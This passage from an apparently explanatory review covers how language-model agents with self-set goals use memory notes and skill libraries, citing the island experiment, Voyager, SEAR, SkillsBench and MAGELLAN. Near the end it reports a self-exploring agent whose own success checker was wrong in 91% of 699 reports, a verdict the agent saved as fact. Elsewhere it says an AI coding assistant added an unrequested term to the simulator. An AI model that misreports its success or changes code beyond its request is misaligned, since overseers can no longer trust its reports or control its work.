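| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
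| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent managed more than 4 |

Twelve cubes are enough for two five-block towers, so building a third requires the hidden use of the rock. If the notes made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 against 2 would occur about 4% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The notes may not have helped with the tallest tower because an agent can learn to stack blocks during the test hour.

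This comparison is close to the two-reset test that Amayuelas and colleagues proposed. Both groups use the same model weights, so the agents with notes did better because of what their files contained.

### How one technique got into the notes

The throwing goal depends on something the researchers didn't know about their own world. Agent 1 had found that a block thrown straight up at full speed from the ground reaches a height of 19.55 units, just short of the Spire's top at 20. In its sixth hour it tried the same throw during a jump. It expected a height of about 26, but the block reached 32.24.

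The agent suspected that a thrown block inherits some of the body's speed, so it planned to throw one on the way down from a jump. If the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, this throw would still go higher than one from the ground. The agent predicted that the downward motion would instead lower the peak. It measured a peak of 16.27, which was lower than that of the throw from the ground.

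The simulator's code confirms the explanation. It sets a block's starting velocity to

v_block = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body

where s is the throwing speed (at most 10), d is the direction, u points straight up and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. A full-speed upward throw from the ground therefore starts at 16. If the body is rising at 10, the throw starts at 19.5. The height a block gains grows with the square of its starting speed, so this block rises about 49% further. If the body is falling at 10, the throw starts at 12.5 and the block rises about 39% less.

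An AI coding assistant wrote the world's code and added the last term, which the researchers hadn't asked for. Six of the 13 agents discovered the effect and tested it.

Agent 1 wrote the rule in its notes. After a later reset, it used the rule to predict the height of a throw from a raised platform and got about 54, when the true figure was 62.03. The agent had the mechanism right, but its numbers were rough. The researchers chose this episode because it was unusually clear, so it doesn't represent a typical hour. But it does show an agent choosing an action because the result would distinguish between two explanations, which comes close to meeting the requirement that a curious agent "act to learn".

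### Deleting one technique at a time

Even if agents score much higher with their notes than with empty ones, that doesn't show that they used the discoveries in those notes. Thirty hours of notes also record routine facts, such as the exact height at which the software accepts a placed block, and already knowing these facts saves an agent time at almost any task.

To find out, Cloos and colleagues edited the notes of three agents:

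1. They chose one piece of knowledge, such as using the rock to make cubes.
2. They erased every mention of it from both memory files and left the rest alone.
3. They gave the original agent and the edited copy five one-hour runs at each of the four goals, or 40 runs for each pair.
4. They compared the scores, goal by goal.

Agent 2 lost the passages on making cubes with the rock. Its average fell from six towers to two, the number the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly.

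After Agent 1 lost the passages on throwing during a jump from its notes, it needed 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire than before, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The note was accurate, but it had led the agent to use its best throw for a task better suited to another method.

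Agent 7's notes contained the false belief that placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably and that towers should be built by throwing. After the researchers removed it, the agent built significantly taller towers.

These results support a causal claim because the two copies of each agent differ only in the deleted passages. If agent 2 had done well because it was generally familiar with the island, it would have kept that advantage after the edit. If editing the files had damaged them in some general way, agent 2 would have got worse at everything and agent 7 would not have improved. Each agent's performance changed on a task where the deleted knowledge mattered.

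The experiment is small, however. The researchers picked three agents, and the five runs for each goal all tested the same notes, so they don't show how often agents acquire notes that matter this much. With five runs on each side, only large differences are statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects on the other goals. Deleting a note shows that the agent relied on it, but not that the agent needed thirty hours of free activity to write it.

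### When a false note protects itself

Agent 12 never climbed onto a platform, either in its thirty hours or in the tests. It had listed as "verified" in its notes that a jump lifts the body by only about 0.02 units, whereas agent 1 measured about 6.5. Agent 12 had presumably read its position at the wrong moment. It then advised its future self that climbing was not worth trying.

The instructions in the memory file told agents to distinguish what they had verified from what they suspected, and to rewrite any belief that turned out to be wrong. This didn't help agent 12, because it thought it had tested its belief. Agent 9 also recorded a false belief as fact, writing that the rock could not be placed. But in its second hour it tried again from a greater height, managed to place the rock, and used it as a step to reach the Spire. Agent 12 followed its own advice not to try, so it never made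 the observation that would have corrected its belief.

*Belief Memory* (2026) describes the same trap in agents that use online tools. A tool fails once, perhaps because of a temporary request limit, and the agent notes that it should avoid the tool. The paper proposes storing several possible explanations with probabilities, so that the agent still has a reason to try the tool again and can then revise the probabilities.

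How often do notes mislead an agent? Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on assigned tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without notes. The failures came from five ways of keeping notes. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a note that the agent had followed:

- In 70 cases the note was wrong.
- In 45 cases the agent misused a valid note.
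- In 41 cases the agent applied a valid note to a situation it didn't fit, much as agent 1 relied too heavily on its jumping throw.
- In 28 cases the agent followed one note when it had a better one.

The remaining failures had no visible link to the notes, and some were probably chance, since agents sometimes fail at tasks they can usually do. The notes still helped overall, raising the agent's average score across eight sets of tasks from 79.5 without notes to 87.0 with a list of short lessons. The score rose to 90.2 when Lee and colleagues linked each lesson to the full record of the attempt it came from and encouraged the agent to consult the record when in doubt. The record often contained the evidence that a lesson was wrong.

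### Notes that get worse with rewriting

A correct note can also get worse as an agent revises it. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls one form of this "summarization drift", in which each new summary drops some rare details until an important exception is lost.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the damage with ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes. The model then went through the puzzles with their correct solutions provided, updating a file of general lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19 with the file in its context. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The repeated updating must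 have caused the decline, since the solutions were the same in both cases.

In a further experiment, they restricted what the model could do with its notes.

| How the model kept its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons as new ones came in | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view, but never changed them | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never reworded them | 64.0% |
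| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the full solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The model wrote worse lessons when it could see its old ones, probably because it built on earlier mistakes. Deleting whole lessons helped. In a shopping task, Zhang and colleagues improved an agent's results by deleting a single entry that had led it to click through page after page instead of buying anything. That entry closely parallels agent 7's false belief about towers.

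More capable models don't avoid the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control of its own notes, and all four models they tried improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without notes. With notes, it reached 80% at its best but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above where it started.

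Eko's two files offer some protection. The agent can't alter its log of events, but the log contains short descriptions instead of full records. After a reset, the agent sees only a one-line summary of each entry unless it opens the file. The file of techniques is less protected, because its instructions tell the agent to merge and rewrite entries. The agents rarely deleted anything, and both files kept growing. That probably limited the damage from rewriting, but it also left false beliefs in place.

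### The later hours

Since notes can improve and then get worse, it matters when the agents on the island did most of their learning. Agent 9 reached the Spire in its second hour, discovered in its third that the rock makes cubes, and worked out the jumping throw in its thirteenth. From the fifteenth hour on, it mainly laid patterns on the ground, first a sundial, a star and a hexagram, and later constellations such as Orion and the Southern Cross. It usually made them from the same twelve cubes, along with the rock and the ring.

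Agent 12 made ground figures for nearly its whole run. At the start of a session it read its list of finished figures and chose one that wasn't on it. These notes kept its projects varied, as better notes did for the program-writing agent of Nachkov and colleagues. But an agent that can make an anchor out of cubes can already make a butterfly, since both require fetching cubes and putting them at chosen coordinates. The agent may therefore have had little left to learn from making more figures.

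Some agents kept making discoveries. Agent 5 confirmed how jumping affects throws in its 23rd hour, and agent 11 reached the Spire for the first time in its last hour. Even agent 9 broke off from its patterns in the 24th hour to build a test corridor, where it worked out the shape the simulator uses for its body.

The tests can't show whether learning slowed, because the researchers tested only agents with no experience and agents with thirty hours of it. The memory files grew at a roughly steady rate, but that doesn't measure learning, since a record of a new constellation adds as much text as a useful technique. The researchers kept hourly copies of the files, so someone could give the notes from hour 5, hour 15 and hour 30 to fresh agents and compare their scores. If the notes from hour 15 worked as well as those from hour 30, the agents would have learned nothing in the second half of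 the run that measurably helps with these four goals.

If the agents kept setting goals that no longer made them more capable, they could still be "autotelic" in the own-sake sense, like the pianist who no longer improves. It would only be an objection to calling them autotelic in the mastery sense. DECSTR uses learning progress to steer its agent towards goals it can learn from, but nothing in the design of these agents does this.

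### Would assigned practice have taught as much?

The agents chose their own projects, but the experiment doesn't show that this choice mattered. Cloos and colleagues compared them only with agents whose notes were empty, not with agents that had spent thirty hours doing assigned tasks or wandering at random. Any thirty hours on the island might have produced equally useful notes.

Most of the agents with empty notes didn't make a key discovery in their one hour, but one did, so the discovery didn't require thirty hours. This agent's assigned goal was to build five-block towers. It built two, decided that this was the maximum and declared itself finished, but the harness kept prompting it to continue. It then explored, fetched the rock from a platform and noticed an extra cube nearby. It threw the rock to see whether more cubes would appear, and by the end of its transcript it had five towers.

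Exploring an environment doesn't guarantee useful notes. When Ye and colleagues limited exploration to ten steps, the resulting summaries lowered the success rate of the model that read them, even when the explorer had been trained specifically to explore.

The missing comparison has been made for a different kind of agent. In *PREPING*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had a frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, prepare notes in several ways before using software tools. They tested it on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as Spotify; BFCL v3, which tests whether it calls functions correctly; and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. In their proposed method, the model invents practice tasks, attempts them, checks whether each was feasible, and writes notes only on those that were.

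| Source of the notes | AppWorld | BFCL v3 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 53.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| The manuals, without any practice | 54.7 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
| Random exploration | 54.7 | 46.1 | 33.1 |
| Exploration steered towards unused tools | 55.6 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| Practice on tasks the model invented | 70.2 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| Practice on tasks people had written | 67.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
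| The test tasks themselves, as they came in | 71.3 | 51.6 | 41.2 |

On AppWorld, practice on invented tasks added 17.1 points and random exploration added 1.6. Having a goal seems to matter there, probably because reaching one requires the agent to combine several tools, whereas an agent exploring at random mostly tries them one by one. It made little difference whether the model or a person set the goals. On BFCL v3, random exploration alone added 12.3 points, compared with 19.3 for practice on invented tasks, so much of the benefit there came from exposure.

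These results make it plausible that self-set goals taught the island agents more than wandering would have, and about as much as assigned goals. But one important difference is that Choi and colleagues told their model to invent tasks that would cover many tools and prepare it for later work, and gave it a record of what it had already practised. Nobody asked the island agents to prepare for anything when they built clocks and butterflies.

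Checking the invented tasks was essential. When Choi and colleagues switched off both the check and the record of earlier practice, success on AppWorld's standard tasks fell to 47.8%, below the 69.6% the model achieved without notes. The notes then included lessons from impossible tasks. Restoring the check alone raised success to 78.2%. The island agents had no such separate check, and each decided for itself what to record as verified.

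## Do skill libraries make self-set projects pay off later?

One reason to keep a skill library alongside free-form notes is that a program is easier to check than a belief in the notes, because the agent can run it. Stored programs also save work, since an agent with a routine for mining iron can call it in one line and think about what to do with the iron.

### Voyager

Voyager, an early agent of this kind, built its library from tasks that a frozen model had proposed. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to Minecraft, a video game with no fixed objective. Players gather materials and make tools, and better tools let them gather better materials, from wood to stone, iron and finally diamond.

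Voyager repeats six steps:

1. Propose a task. The harness tells GPT-4 where the agent is, what it owns, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. The prompt sets the overall aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible" and asks for a next task that isn't too hard yet.
2. Write a program. GPT-4 writes code that controls the character, with related programs from the library in view.
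3. Run and revise. The harness runs the code and returns any errors and progress messages, for example that the agent needs seven more iron ingots. GPT-4 then corrects the program.
4. Check. A second instance of GPT-4 looks at the task and the agent's state, decides whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests a remedy if it hasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
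5. Store. When a program works, the smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a description of it. The harness converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and files the program under it.
6. Retrieve. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion. The harness converts this into an embedding too, along with feedback from the game, and fetches the five programs whose descriptions are closest.

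In Voyager, the description in a library entry corresponds to a goal, and the program to a policy. The second instance of GPT-4 acts as the reward function. The list of failed tasks gives GPT-4 rough information about what the agent can't do yet, although Voyager, unlike DECSTR, doesn't compute learning progress.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents the researchers tried. Its skill library contributed little to early progress. With the library, Voyager needed 6 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, 11 for a stone tool and 21 for an iron one. Without it, Voyager needed 7, 9 and 29. Only the full version made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. These differences could easily be chance, because each version had only three runs and the results varied widely.

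A second test comes closer to measuring whether earlier projects helped with later tasks. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world, emptied its inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen before.

| Task in the new world | Rounds needed with the library | Rounds needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3 runs succeeded) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
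| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The agent with no library still succeeded in 11 of its 12 attempts, so the stored programs mostly saved time on goals that GPT-4 could reach anyway. They were more valuable to AutoGPT, a weaker agent also built on GPT-4, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

### Revising a skill after it fails

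Voyager stores a program once it has worked. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a later system in which a frozen model also revises its stored skills. Each skill is a folder of instructions, prompts and code. The model's tasks come from two benchmarks rather than from goals it sets itself. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions.

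After a wrong answer, the system searches the record of the attempt for the skill most responsible and rewrites its instructions or code. If a skill has failed too often over a minimum number of uses, the system restructures it or writes a new one. It then tests the revised skill on a case it invents and restores the old version if the revision fails. This guards against the kind of damage that repeated rewriting did to notes in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

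The system's accuracy on test questions was 13.7 percentage points higher on GAIA and 20.8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam than that of a version whose skills didn't evolve. Skills carried over best when the new questions came from the same fields as the old ones. The system could also compare each answer with the correct one, which is help that an agent with self-set goals would lack.

### Stored, reused and useful

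*Memento-Skills* includes a formula for how a library changes the behaviour of a frozen model:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here, s is the situation, M is the library, and c is one of its skills. The router, which selects skills, picks c with probability μ. With c in its context, the frozen model takes action a with probability p. The function p never changes, but the agent's overall policy π changes whenever M does.

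The formula separates three easily confused things. An agent has stored a skill if c is in M. It reuses the skill if the router picks c for a later task. The skill is useful if the model does better with c in its context than without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes the right action 90% of the time with a good skill and 20% of the time with any other. If the router picks the good skill in 80% of cases, the agent acts correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If the router picks it from the same library in only 10% of cases, the probability falls to 27%.

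Researchers often add a skill library alongside other changes, so a higher score afterward doesn't show whether the agent reuses anything from the library. For example, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with the robot-programming system ASPIRE in which success rose from 14% to 62%. The researchers had added both a skill library and an engine that records what the robot saw and reruns repaired programs, so the library's share of the gain is unknown.

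### Two libraries that went unused

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked directly for reuse in two systems that solve assigned mathematics problems. Both systems' developers had reported higher accuracy and attributed it to a growing library.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs, which the program Isabelle checks, and saves lemmas, small results meant for use in later proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had saved, only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. The model might have reworded lemmas when reusing them, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also searched for lemma names. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

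TroVE writes Python programs for word problems and stores helper functions. It makes 15 attempts at each problem: five without the library, five that try to create a new function and five that try to use a stored one. It then takes the most common answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 problems, it stored only 15 functions. A stored function was reused in a correct solution only three times. Those cases involved two functions, one that tests whether a number is prime and one that tests whether it is a perfect square.

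Stored lemmas could still have helped indirectly, as examples for the model to imitate. To test this, the researchers gave LEGO-Prover a separate store for each problem, so that nothing could pass from one to another. On a sample of 12 problems, it solved one fewer than with a shared store. They also replaced TroVE's library attempts with more attempts of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested. They think the original gains came from retrying failed steps in LEGO-Prover and from voting among many attempts in TroVE.

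The sample for LEGO-Prover was small, and both experiments used models that are now old. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the word problems had little in common beyond what standard Python libraries already provide, which would leave few learned skills to reuse. Self-set projects could have the same problem, since an agent that moves from calculators to constellations may never need the same procedure twice.

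### Agents that do reuse their skills

Reuse is more common when tasks resemble one another. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) had a frozen agent work through fixed lists of tasks in four desktop programs, repeating each list 20 to 40 times. A separate model wrote and revised skills after each pass, and the agent could consult them from the sixth pass on. In the image editor GIMP, the agent looked up at least one skill in 82.4% of its runs, and 43.3% of these retrievals returned a skill that came from a different task.

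The agent therefore treated the library as a shared resource, but looking up a skill doesn't show that the agent followed it or that the skill helped. Hu and colleagues also ran a second agent whose library stayed empty. Neither agent had any skills during the first five passes, so any difference between them in that period must have come from something other than skills, such as chance. The table shows the skill-using agent's lead in percentage points.

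| Program | Lead while both libraries were empty | Lead once skills were available | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP | −4.0 | +5.7 | +9.7 |
| VLC | +4.7 | +18.6 | +13.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer | +9.1 | +11.8 | +2.7 |
| Thunderbird | −6.7 | +12.4 | +19.1 |

All four changes favour the library. However, each agent ran only once per program, and the early leads show how far two runs can differ without any skills. In Writer, most of the later lead existed before the first skill. Every pass also used the same tasks, so the scores don't show whether the skills would help with new goals.

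Revising a skill sometimes didn't help. In GIMP, the system repeatedly edited a skill for making an image's background transparent, yet the agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 passes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the frozen models may have been unable to choose or locate the right clicks, which better instructions wouldn't necessarily fix.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with robots, most of them simulated. Recent language models wrote control programs for 330 simulated tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. In most of these runs, the model had an hour or two to write, test and revise a program for an assigned task. The harness then saved skills and written lessons from the best version and passed them to the next task. In control runs, every task began with an empty library.

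In three runs through the first half of the hardest set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 reused 202 different stored skills, importing them a total of 660 times. Other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. One routine for gripping a bowl by its rim, written because the bowl was wider than the gripper, was used in 66 later programs.

The models' final programs still used only about a fifth of the code files stored in their libraries, and the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. The skills that carried over to a different simulator were general routines for gripping and moving rather than solutions to particular tasks.

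These counts leave out skills that a model reads without importing. DeepSeek-v4-flash rarely imported stored code, yet it gained 18 points from its library on one set of 160 tasks. It may have learned from the written lessons or imitated the code. An import count is therefore better evidence of reuse than of its absence.

### When reuse helps and when it hurts

*SEAR* gives one example of an inherited skill helping with a later task. Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its program turned the gripper to match the banana's recorded orientation, the fingers landed on top of the fruit, and all ten test attempts failed. With the library, it called a skill, from an earlier banana task, that finds the fruit's long axis and pinches across it, and all ten attempts succeeded.

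Across models and sets of tasks, the library helped most when the model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without it, adding 12.0 points on average. When the model succeeded less than 30% of the time, the library added only 3.0 points, partly because weak models stored little worth using. When the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, the average gain was 0.9 points.

Some of this could have been luck, since running the same agent again often gives a different score. Wang and colleagues took the tasks on which a model had scored zero in two runs without a library and compared two further runs, one with a library and one without. The model had some success on 32.5% of these tasks with the library and 22.5% without it, so trying again explains much of the apparent improvement, but not all of it.

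One model, GPT-5.6-sol, did worse with the skills it had saved. The researchers gave it skill libraries from different sources and measured its success on the hardest set of tasks.

| Library given to GPT-5.6-sol | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
| Kimi-k3's | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5's | 60.6% |

GPT-5.6-sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, while the other models had stored more routines for controlling the gripper. GPT-5.6-sol reused measurements from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in a new scene. It could clearly use good skills, so its difficulty was in writing them.

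### Skills written before any practice

Results look much worse for skills that models write themselves in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 87 professional tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, with expert-written skills for each. The researchers tested each of three agents with no skills, with skills the agent had written, and with the experts' skills.

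| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while expert-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. But the agents had to write their skills before practising. In one session, the model read the task and wrote the skills, under the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." In a fresh session, it attempted the task with those skills available. The experiment therefore tests whether a model gains from writing down what it already knows, and doesn't show that skills distilled from practice fail.

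One task suggests why writing advice in advance helps so little. The agent had to identify flood risks from records of river flow. With the experts' skill, which named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this, the average pass rate across all the agents tested rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. A model that wouldn't think of that distribution while solving the problem is unlikely to think of it while writing advice beforehand.

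That explains why self-written skills might not help, but not why scores fell. Li and colleagues examined a small selection of runs with extreme results and found several causes. Some agents put their effort into writing skills and never finished the task, while others trusted a faulty script. In one case, a script for reading vital signs from radar had such loose limits on plausible values that it accepted its own implausible output. However, 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined showed no sign that the agent had looked at its skills. Skills can't mislead an agent that doesn't read them, so the fall in those agents' scores remains partly unexplained.

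Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) asked models in a second benchmark, *FinSkillBench*, to write one to three skills before answering each investment-management problem. The models loaded these skills in 97.7% of cases and used about twice as many tokens, but their average score rose by only 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be chance. Expert-made packages added 16.2 points, though these included tested calculation tools that the other agents didn't have.

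In *SEAR*, by contrast, models saved skills only after running programs and seeing whether they worked. These skills were often useful, sometimes to a different model. The tasks in these studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but practice could plausibly explain the different results. When a model tries to grasp a banana and fails, for example, it gets information about the banana that it couldn't have written down beforehand.

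### Finding one skill among thousands

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and concluded that useful skills can become harder to retrieve as a library grows if it remains one undivided list. Li also warns that agents can use their skills frequently without benefiting from them.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen with Voyager's method of fetching the five skills that most closely match a request. Suppose only one skill is right for a task, and each wrong skill has a 1% chance of matching the request more closely than the right one. The agent sees the right skill only if fewer than five wrong ones outrank it.

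| Wrong skills in the library | Expected number that outrank the right one | Chance that the agent sees the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | More than 99% |
| 500 | 5 | About 44% |
| 1,000 | 10 | About 3% |

The 1% is a made-up number, and the calculation treats the wrong skills as independent. In a real library, many entries are near-copies, which can together crowd out the right skill. In *SEAR*, each run left about a hundred or more skills that newer versions had replaced.

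The underlying problem is that similar texts can need different procedures. *Memento-Skills* gives the fictional example of a help desk system that retrieves password-reset advice when a customer asks for a refund, because the two requests have very similar embeddings. *Memento-Skills* therefore trains its router, separately from the frozen language model, to predict which skill will lead to success. A language model generates the training requests, including some for which a skill that looks relevant would be wrong.

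Fetching more skills each time can create other problems. In *SkillsBench*, expert skills raised scores by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three of them, and by 10.1 points on tasks that came with four or more. The tasks differed, so the number of skills may not be the cause, but extra skills do take up context and can contradict each other. The GIMP agent received only names and short descriptions until it requested a full skill. That works for a library of 27 skills, but with thousands, even a list of names becomes long.

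### Skills from goals the agent chose

Most of this evidence comes from assigned tasks. The systems also differ in how the agent found out whether it had succeeded.

| System | Who chose the tasks | What judged success |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-4, within an aim set by the researchers | A second instance of GPT-4 |
| Memento-Skills | The researchers | A judge with the correct answers |
| LEGO-Prover | The researchers | A proof checker |
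| TroVE | The researchers | A vote among its own attempts |
| Desktop agent of Hu and colleagues | The researchers | The benchmark's scoring program |
| SEAR, main runs | The researchers | A separate scoring program |
| SEAR, self-exploration | The agent | Checks the agent wrote |
| SkillsBench, self-written skills | The researchers | Nothing, since writing came before any attempt |

In the self-exploration runs of *SEAR*, the harness placed the agent in a series of scenes without instructions or a judge. The agent started with a skill library from earlier assigned work, proposed its own practice tasks and added new skills to the library. It also maintained one general program to take an instruction and call the right routines. The researchers froze this program at four points in one run of Claude Opus 5 and tested each version on the same 44 tasks, which the agent had never been given.

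Success rose from 15.5% to 31.6% between the first version and the last, and from 5.8% to 22.5% on 12 tasks set in scenes the agent had never explored. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, and no language model was running while the program controlled the robot, so the improvement must have come from changes in the stored code. The gains also appeared where one would expect if the agent was reusing skills. In unexplored scenes, the last version succeeded in 52% of attempts at tasks whose routines already worked elsewhere, but in 1% of attempts at tasks that needed a routine the agent had never got to work, such as taking an object out of a container.

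This is good evidence that practice on self-set goals can improve performance on held-out ones, but it comes from a single run, and the experiment had no comparison group that spent the same time on assigned practice or random movement. The agent was also practising to follow later instructions, much like the model in *PREPING* that invented tasks to prepare for using software tools. An agent that builds constellations for their own sake might store less that is useful later.

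An agent that sets its own goals also has to judge its own success, and an error in that judgement can spoil the whole library. In another self-exploration run, Opus wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the checker on 16 attempts, and in the only three that failed, the object hadn't moved at all. The checker later reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Since each report of success ended the attempt, the agent often stopped without trying another grasp. It also saved the checker's verdict as a fact, which was passed on to every later session. This run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the faulty checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

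Agents may also practise under conditions that are too easy. When Wang and colleagues moved to real robots, they assigned the tasks, but the agent had to reset the scene itself after each attempt. In one task, which was to push a T-shaped block into position, the block needed more than a quarter turn in only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes, which a person arranged. Across the five physical tasks, six practice runs ended because the agent had succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes.

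Even when an agent checks its work properly, its choice of goals limits how useful its library can be. The small model in Nachkov and colleagues' study kept proposing calculators and prime-number checkers. A library of these would be correct and easy to search but almost useless. A self-set project pays off through a library only if the agent works on something it can't yet do reliably, finds out whether it has succeeded, and later meets a goal that needs the same routine.

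## What changes when self-set goals update the weights?

When Claude Opus 5 practised on its own tasks in *SEAR*, the robot's control program improved while the language model stayed the same. In DECSTR, practice changes the neural network that chooses the movements. Several research groups have tried to make language-model agents learn more like DECSTR. Their systems differ in which part learns and how much control the agent has over its goals.

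### LMA3: a frozen model directs the practice

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, put ChatGPT in charge of the goals of an agent called LMA3. The agent played a text game set in a kitchen, where it could pick up, cut and cook food, and it started without a list of goals. ChatGPT had three roles:

- As relabeller, it read the record of each 25-step episode and listed up to ten things the agent had achieved.
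- As judge, it decided whether the agent had reached each goal.
- As goal generator, from the 4,000th episode on, it proposed an ambitious goal and split it into two to four steps that the agent could already do.

The part of LMA3 that learns, which Colas and colleagues describe as a goal-conditioned policy, is a dictionary with no neural network. For each goal description, it stores the shortest sequence of actions that has reached the goal. To fry a potato and put it on a chair, the agent replays the stored sequence for each step and then tries some random actions. ChatGPT's weights never change, so LMA3 is more like Voyager's skill library than DECSTR's policy. Replaying a fixed sequence works only because the game put every object back in the same place before each episode. If someone moved the knife, the agent's sequence for slicing a potato would probably fail.

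The agent collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. The researchers also wrote 69 goals, such as slicing a particular potato, and withheld them from the agent. Once a hand-written program had relabelled the stored sequences, the agent could reach 98% of these goals. A version without ChatGPT's proposals also reached 98%, so for simple goals the relabelling seems to have mattered more than inventing ambitious ones. In a check of 100 episodes, ChatGPT missed 9% of real successes and counted 9% of failures as successes.

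The researchers used a dictionary partly because of cost. A single run cost about $240 in ChatGPT fees, and they estimated that training a capable neural network would take about a hundred times as many episodes.

### MAGELLAN: training the language model where it is improving

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself. Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million parameters, controlled a character in Little-Zoo, a text world of plants, animals and furniture. At each step, the model read a description of the scene and a goal, then chose one of eight actions. Reinforcement learning made successful actions more likely by adjusting a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original network.

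A goal in Little-Zoo combines an instruction with a starting scene, so an instruction may be possible in one scene and impossible in another. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to get plants. In the main experiment, about 80% of the 25,000 goals were impossible, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. An agent that chose goals at random would attempt one of those 25 about once in a thousand episodes.

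DECSTR keeps a tally of successes for each group of goals. Without an expert to group the goals in Little-Zoo, each goal would need its own tally, and a run of 500,000 episodes would allow an average of only 20 attempts at each. MAGELLAN replaces the tallies with predictions. A second adapter on the same language model learns to estimate C(g), the probability that the agent will succeed at goal g. The system keeps earlier versions of this estimator and calculates learning progress as

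LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Suppose the estimated chance of the agent growing a lion in some scene rises from 10% to 40%. Learning progress is 0.30, so the agent becomes likely to practise this goal. A grasping goal that stays at 99% and an impossible goal that stays at 0% both have zero learning progress. The language model represents similar goals in similar ways, so success with one animal also raises the estimates for related goals that the agent has never tried. The agent still picks a random goal 20% of the time at the end of training, and more often before that.

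Gaven and colleagues compared several methods, running each eight times. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-made goal groups to reach 90% success in every category of achievable goals. An agent that kept a separate tally for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. An agent with expert-made groups learned faster than MAGELLAN because one group contained all the impossible goals, so the agent could quickly dismiss them together.

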